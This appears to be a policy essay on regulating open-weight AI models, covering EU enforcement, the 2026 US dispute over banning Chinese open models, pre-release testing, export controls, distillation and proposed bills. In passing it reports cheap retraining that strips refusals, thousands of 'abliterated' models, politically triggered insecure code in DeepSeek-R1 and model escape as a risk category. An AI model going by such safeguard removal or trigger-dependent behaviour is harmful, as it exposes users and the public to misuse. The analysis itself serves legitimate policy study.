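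The rule is much less effective against someone who retrains the model to remove its refusals and posts the result anonymously. Such retraining can cost less than $500, as it did with Kimi K2.5, and it's doubtful that so cheap a change would make someone a provider. Even if it did, the AI Office would still have to find them. The original developer is easier to reach, and under the Code it should already consider retraining before release. Regulators should therefore concentrate on whether that assessment was adequate. They could fairly hold Mistral responsible for treating removable safeguards as reliable, though not for every later modification.

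#### Developers outside the Union

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Moonshot and DeepSeek can therefore have the same duties as Mistral. Article 54 also requires developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU, unless their models are open-source and pose no systemic risk.

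Enforcement depends on what a company could lose. Meta has a large European business and would find it hard to ignore a fine, even though it didn't sign the Code. A Chinese developer with few customers or assets in Europe has less reason to cooperate. The Commission could still threaten its access to European customers, which may matter to a company that earns money from its API or licensing its models to hosts. If that threat failed, the Commission could keep the model out of legitimate European products, but people in Europe could still download the weights from a site outside Europe.

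## The American dispute over restricting open weights

Like the European Union, the United States can regulate companies that sell or host a Chinese model, but it can't reach every downloaded copy. In July 2026 American technology companies became worried that officials would try anyway. On the 24th they published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and more than 70 by the following Monday, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August.

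Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July, denying that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban.

### What prompted the letter

Nobody had published a proposal to ban open weights. The signatories were reacting to reports about Chinese models in particular. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had considered the year before:

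- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence
- issuing an official warning about Chinese AI companies
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open models

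Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four. After some of those officials had left, K3 revived the idea. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley.

The letter defends open weights in general, although the measures it opposes are aimed at Chinese companies. The two issues overlap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and American companies have built on them. Blocking those models would take away much of what the signatories want to protect.

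Amodei also opposed such a ban. He argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping misuse, because attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

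OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as siding with Anthropic on 22 July, but OpenAI signed the letter that weekend.

### Testing before a release that can't be undone

Amodei wants a legal requirement to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for letting the government block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In July, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*.

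A developer can publish a model's weights after a two-month delay, but can't take them back once they are published. Suppose immediate publication is worth 10 units to legitimate users, a two-month delay reduces that to 9, and there is a 5% chance that the model would cause 100 units of harm. Publishing immediately is then worth 10 − 5, or 5 units on average. Suppose also that testing during the delay catches nine in ten dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. The developer then publishes 95.5% of the time, including the 0.5% of the time when testing misses a dangerous model. Waiting is therefore worth 0.955 × 9 − 0.005 × 100, or about 8.1 units on average, compared with 5 for publishing immediately.

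But if attackers can already download a similar model, publication might add only 10 units of harm instead of 100. Publishing immediately is then worth 9.5 units and waiting about 8.5. With these invented numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if publishing a dangerous model would add more than about 31 units of harm. Much of the American dispute is about how much harm publication would add, which is called marginal risk.

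Some evidence also suggests that control after release is useful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. If those people had been running a downloaded model, its developer would probably never have known.

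American tests don't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's support. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. DeepSeek's December policy makes that a little more plausible, since at least one Chinese developer now accepts in principle that some weights should stay private. Until there is an agreement, an American rule can only stop American developers from adding to the risk.

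### The case for keeping weights open

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their first argument against prohibition is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find flaws and simulate attacks. In the best-known example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to analyse an attack, but that task didn't require the most capable model available.

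Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines to market, as roughly the best case for defenders. This seems right, and it suggests that the letter's argument applies mainly to cyberattacks, where companies can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it, though many small ones patch late.

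The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine a model and strengthen it. Research on safeguards supports part of this. Hossain and colleagues could show how easily retraining removes refusals only because they had the weights of 21 models. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software has a weak point. People who run web servers want bug fixes and install them, whereas someone misusing an AI model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

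Open weights also have the more straightforward benefit of increasing competition. Any company with enough processors can host an open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing, and customers who run a model themselves can't be locked in. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In June, for example, a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

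A final argument is that restrictions would be futile. Tom's Hardware notes that an American ban on Chinese models could be nearly impossible to enforce because their weights can be downloaded. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. If American developers stopped publishing weights, many users would presumably switch to Chinese models, and attackers would lose very little.

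This is a strong argument for publishing American models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese ones people can already download, but it doesn't justify publishing one that is well ahead of them. Publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra, for example, would give attackers capabilities that no downloadable Chinese model yet has.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies claiming this protection commit in exchange to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

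This plan has the advantage of not restricting anyone who declines the bargain. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. A reliable supply of tested American models could draw users away from Chinese models without a ban. It could also help defenders who need to run a model on their own machines.

However, the schedule could easily conflict with the evaluation. Moonshot and Mistral both announced release dates for their weights before outside testers could have finished a thorough evaluation. A company that risked losing its antitrust protection by missing a date would have even more reason to want its model to pass. The plan would need to let a company miss a date without penalty when a model fails, and the evaluators would need to be independent of both the company and the schedule.

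The institute admits that few models are suitable, since they must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their developers' intellectual property. The range may be even narrower than it thinks. If open models trail leading proprietary models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, an American company that wanted to match them in December 2026 would have to publish a model about as capable as the leading ones from May to August. Anthropic's strongest model from that period was Mythos 5, which the company placed near its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons. An independent evaluator would be unlikely to approve the release of its weights.

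A company could publish a smaller model, or one trained without the most dangerous knowledge. Some customers would accept weaker performance from a supplier they trusted. Meta has already published Muse Spark Open without any such bargain, so commercial motives may produce some of the releases the institute wants. But one release doesn't give developers the predictability the plan is meant to provide.

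### Chips, distillation and hosting

The government could restrict what developers need to build a model or what users need to run it, instead of regulating publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most important candidate for restriction. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips, because China's own chip production is limited. He wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He worries mainly that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority or use AI for repression, a risk that doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. Slowing Chinese training would also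 slow the development of China's open models.

Chip controls don't limit American open releases, and they work before there is anything to download. But enforcement is difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped restricted chips reach China. The allegations have led to a push in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Chip controls also do nothing about K3 or any other model that is already public.

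The second candidate is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch, and Amodei says it therefore partly defeats the chip controls and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. In an April memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities of exploiting American models in this way (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Associated Press, 2026).

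The two sides agree more about distillation than about other issues. The letter's signatories defend it as a normal technique but accept targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, and Amodei agrees with that approach. Unlawful copying is hard to stop in practice. A company can ban accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but an operation with thousands of fake accounts can look like many ordinary customers.

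Governments can also restrict hosted access, as the June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. That order took effect almost immediately, but people abroad could still download open models that, according to Anthropic, could do some of the same work. Export controls seem poorly suited to removing an ability that is already widely available.

Pressuring American companies that host Chinese models also does little to prevent misuse, because attackers can find hosts elsewhere. It is easier to justify as a way to protect the models' users. The Manhattan Institute cites a CrowdStrike study in which mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or similar topics made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. The CrowdStrike finding is a reason to be careful with Chinese models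 in government systems and power grids, but it isn't evidence that publishing weights is dangerous in itself.

### Federal policy since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish their weights. The administration has mostly kept to that position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in the week of the letter, the administration was backing open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work.

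Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The government kept the resulting framework secret. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

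Testing matters most for open weights before release, but a company can decline the tests, and outsiders don't know which results would worry the government. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the test methods secret. Export rules have long included similar public thresholds, such as how strong encryption must be before controls apply.

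Several proposals in Congress would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers two bills from Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of which would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill on shutting systems down, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes one on audits and disclosure. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft that Anthropic has privately sent to lawmakers.

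| Proposal | Main requirement | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review for up to 60 days before release, after which the developer must generally follow the agency's recommendations | Could delay or stop publication |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep the ability to shut down covered systems | Developers can't do this for downloaded copies |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, model cards, risk management and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size | More information about a model's risks |
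| CHINA FIREWALL Act | No Chinese open-weight models on federal devices or in software that agencies buy | Limits official use only |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing and outside review; the Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Could stop publication if the judge acts in time |

These bills would fit hosted models better than published ones. The American AI Security Act allows release if the government misses its deadline. That is a reasonable protection for a company that hosts its model, because the NSA could still finish its review and the company could then change the model. If the company has published the weights, the review comes too late. The bill would be safer if a missed deadline allowed hosting but not publication.

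The AI Kill Switch Act could amount to a ban on publishing some models, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. But the act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model that its developer gives away may not meet the revenue condition.

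Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Considering only near-term risk makes sense for a hosted model because the government can return to court if attackers find new methods. Published weights stay available long after release, so a judge deciding whether to stop an open release should also consider what attackers could do with the model after a year or two of better tools and retraining.

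On 30 November, Amodei added a public outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe. Such a rule would also cover sufficiently capable American open-weight models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

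Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes mandatory rules more likely. But their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. New limits on chip exports may pass sooner because they already have support in both parties.

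### State laws and who may override them

The states acted before Congress. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes the New York law as imposing transparency, safety and incident-reporting duties on large frontier developers. Amodei lists both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

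The California and New York laws don't seem to have a separate rule for published weights. They apply based on the developer's size and the model's power. A large company that publishes weights can meet a duty to disclose its safety plans as easily as one that sells access. Incident reporting works less well for published weights, as under the European rules, because the developer can't see how people use a downloaded model.

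The bigger uncertainty is whether these laws will survive. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Issues National AI Policy Framework* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a national framework that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

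One of that bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since moved away from this approach. Her 19 November outline would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Amodei took a similar position in his essay. Lotz quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That position does not fit well with Anthropic's draft, which Baker Botts says would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The state laws Anthropic supported mainly cover these subjects, so the company should explain which version it now wants.

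### Whether restrictions protect incumbents

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source didn't identify the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim against Amodei's denial.

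Even a rule that treats all models equally favours closed ones, whatever the motives behind it. A closed developer can pass a safety test by adding filters and monitoring, while a developer of open weights has to show that the model is safe without them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattack credible but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Testing is also a fixed cost, and a small developer would struggle to pay for the kind of retraining OpenAI did to test gpt-oss.

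Anthropic's June framework would address the cost by covering developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This protects start-ups and universities, but a smaller company could publish a dangerous model without being covered, even though a biological weapon made with that model's help would do just as much damage. A better rule would require cheap screening tests for every model above some level of training compute, and expensive tests only for those that came close to a danger threshold. The government could pay for the screening.

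Amodei's other proposals would also help Anthropic commercially, by leaving Chinese competitors with fewer chips and by reducing distillation. The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to them. Since nearly everyone in the dispute would profit from their own recommendation, checking their factual claims is more useful than examining their motives.

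### The facts in dispute

How much American restraint matters depends largely on how much more capable American open models would be than Chinese ones. At present the difference would probably be small. Mistral ranks its Large 4 ahead of other Western open models but behind Chinese ones, so an American release of similar strength would add little. This could change quickly if an American company released an open model nearly as capable as its best proprietary one. Cyber tests can measure the gap, and AISI and CAISI already run them on both open and proprietary models. Comparable public results for biology are much scarcer.

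In cybersecurity, it is uncertain whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's experience is some evidence that it does. GPT-6 Cyber's work on Firefox shows that defenders can also gain a lot from a model with private weights. Neither case shows how much attackers gained over the same period. The evidence in biology is less direct, but vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute, which favours Amodei's side.

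The effect of chip controls is also hard to measure. On narrow cyber tasks, open models have moved closer to the frontier despite existing controls. That might mean the controls don't work, or that the gap would have closed faster without them. Better estimates of smuggling and distillation would help distinguish these explanations, but governments and companies that already support tighter controls hold much of the evidence.

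The sides also disagree about how much harm open weights have caused so far. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under the term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Uncensored models are therefore easy to find, but the count does not show what people do with them. Baker Botts points out that incidents that leading AI companies recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. This is some reassurance about hosted models but much less about open ones, because their developers have no record of how people use them.
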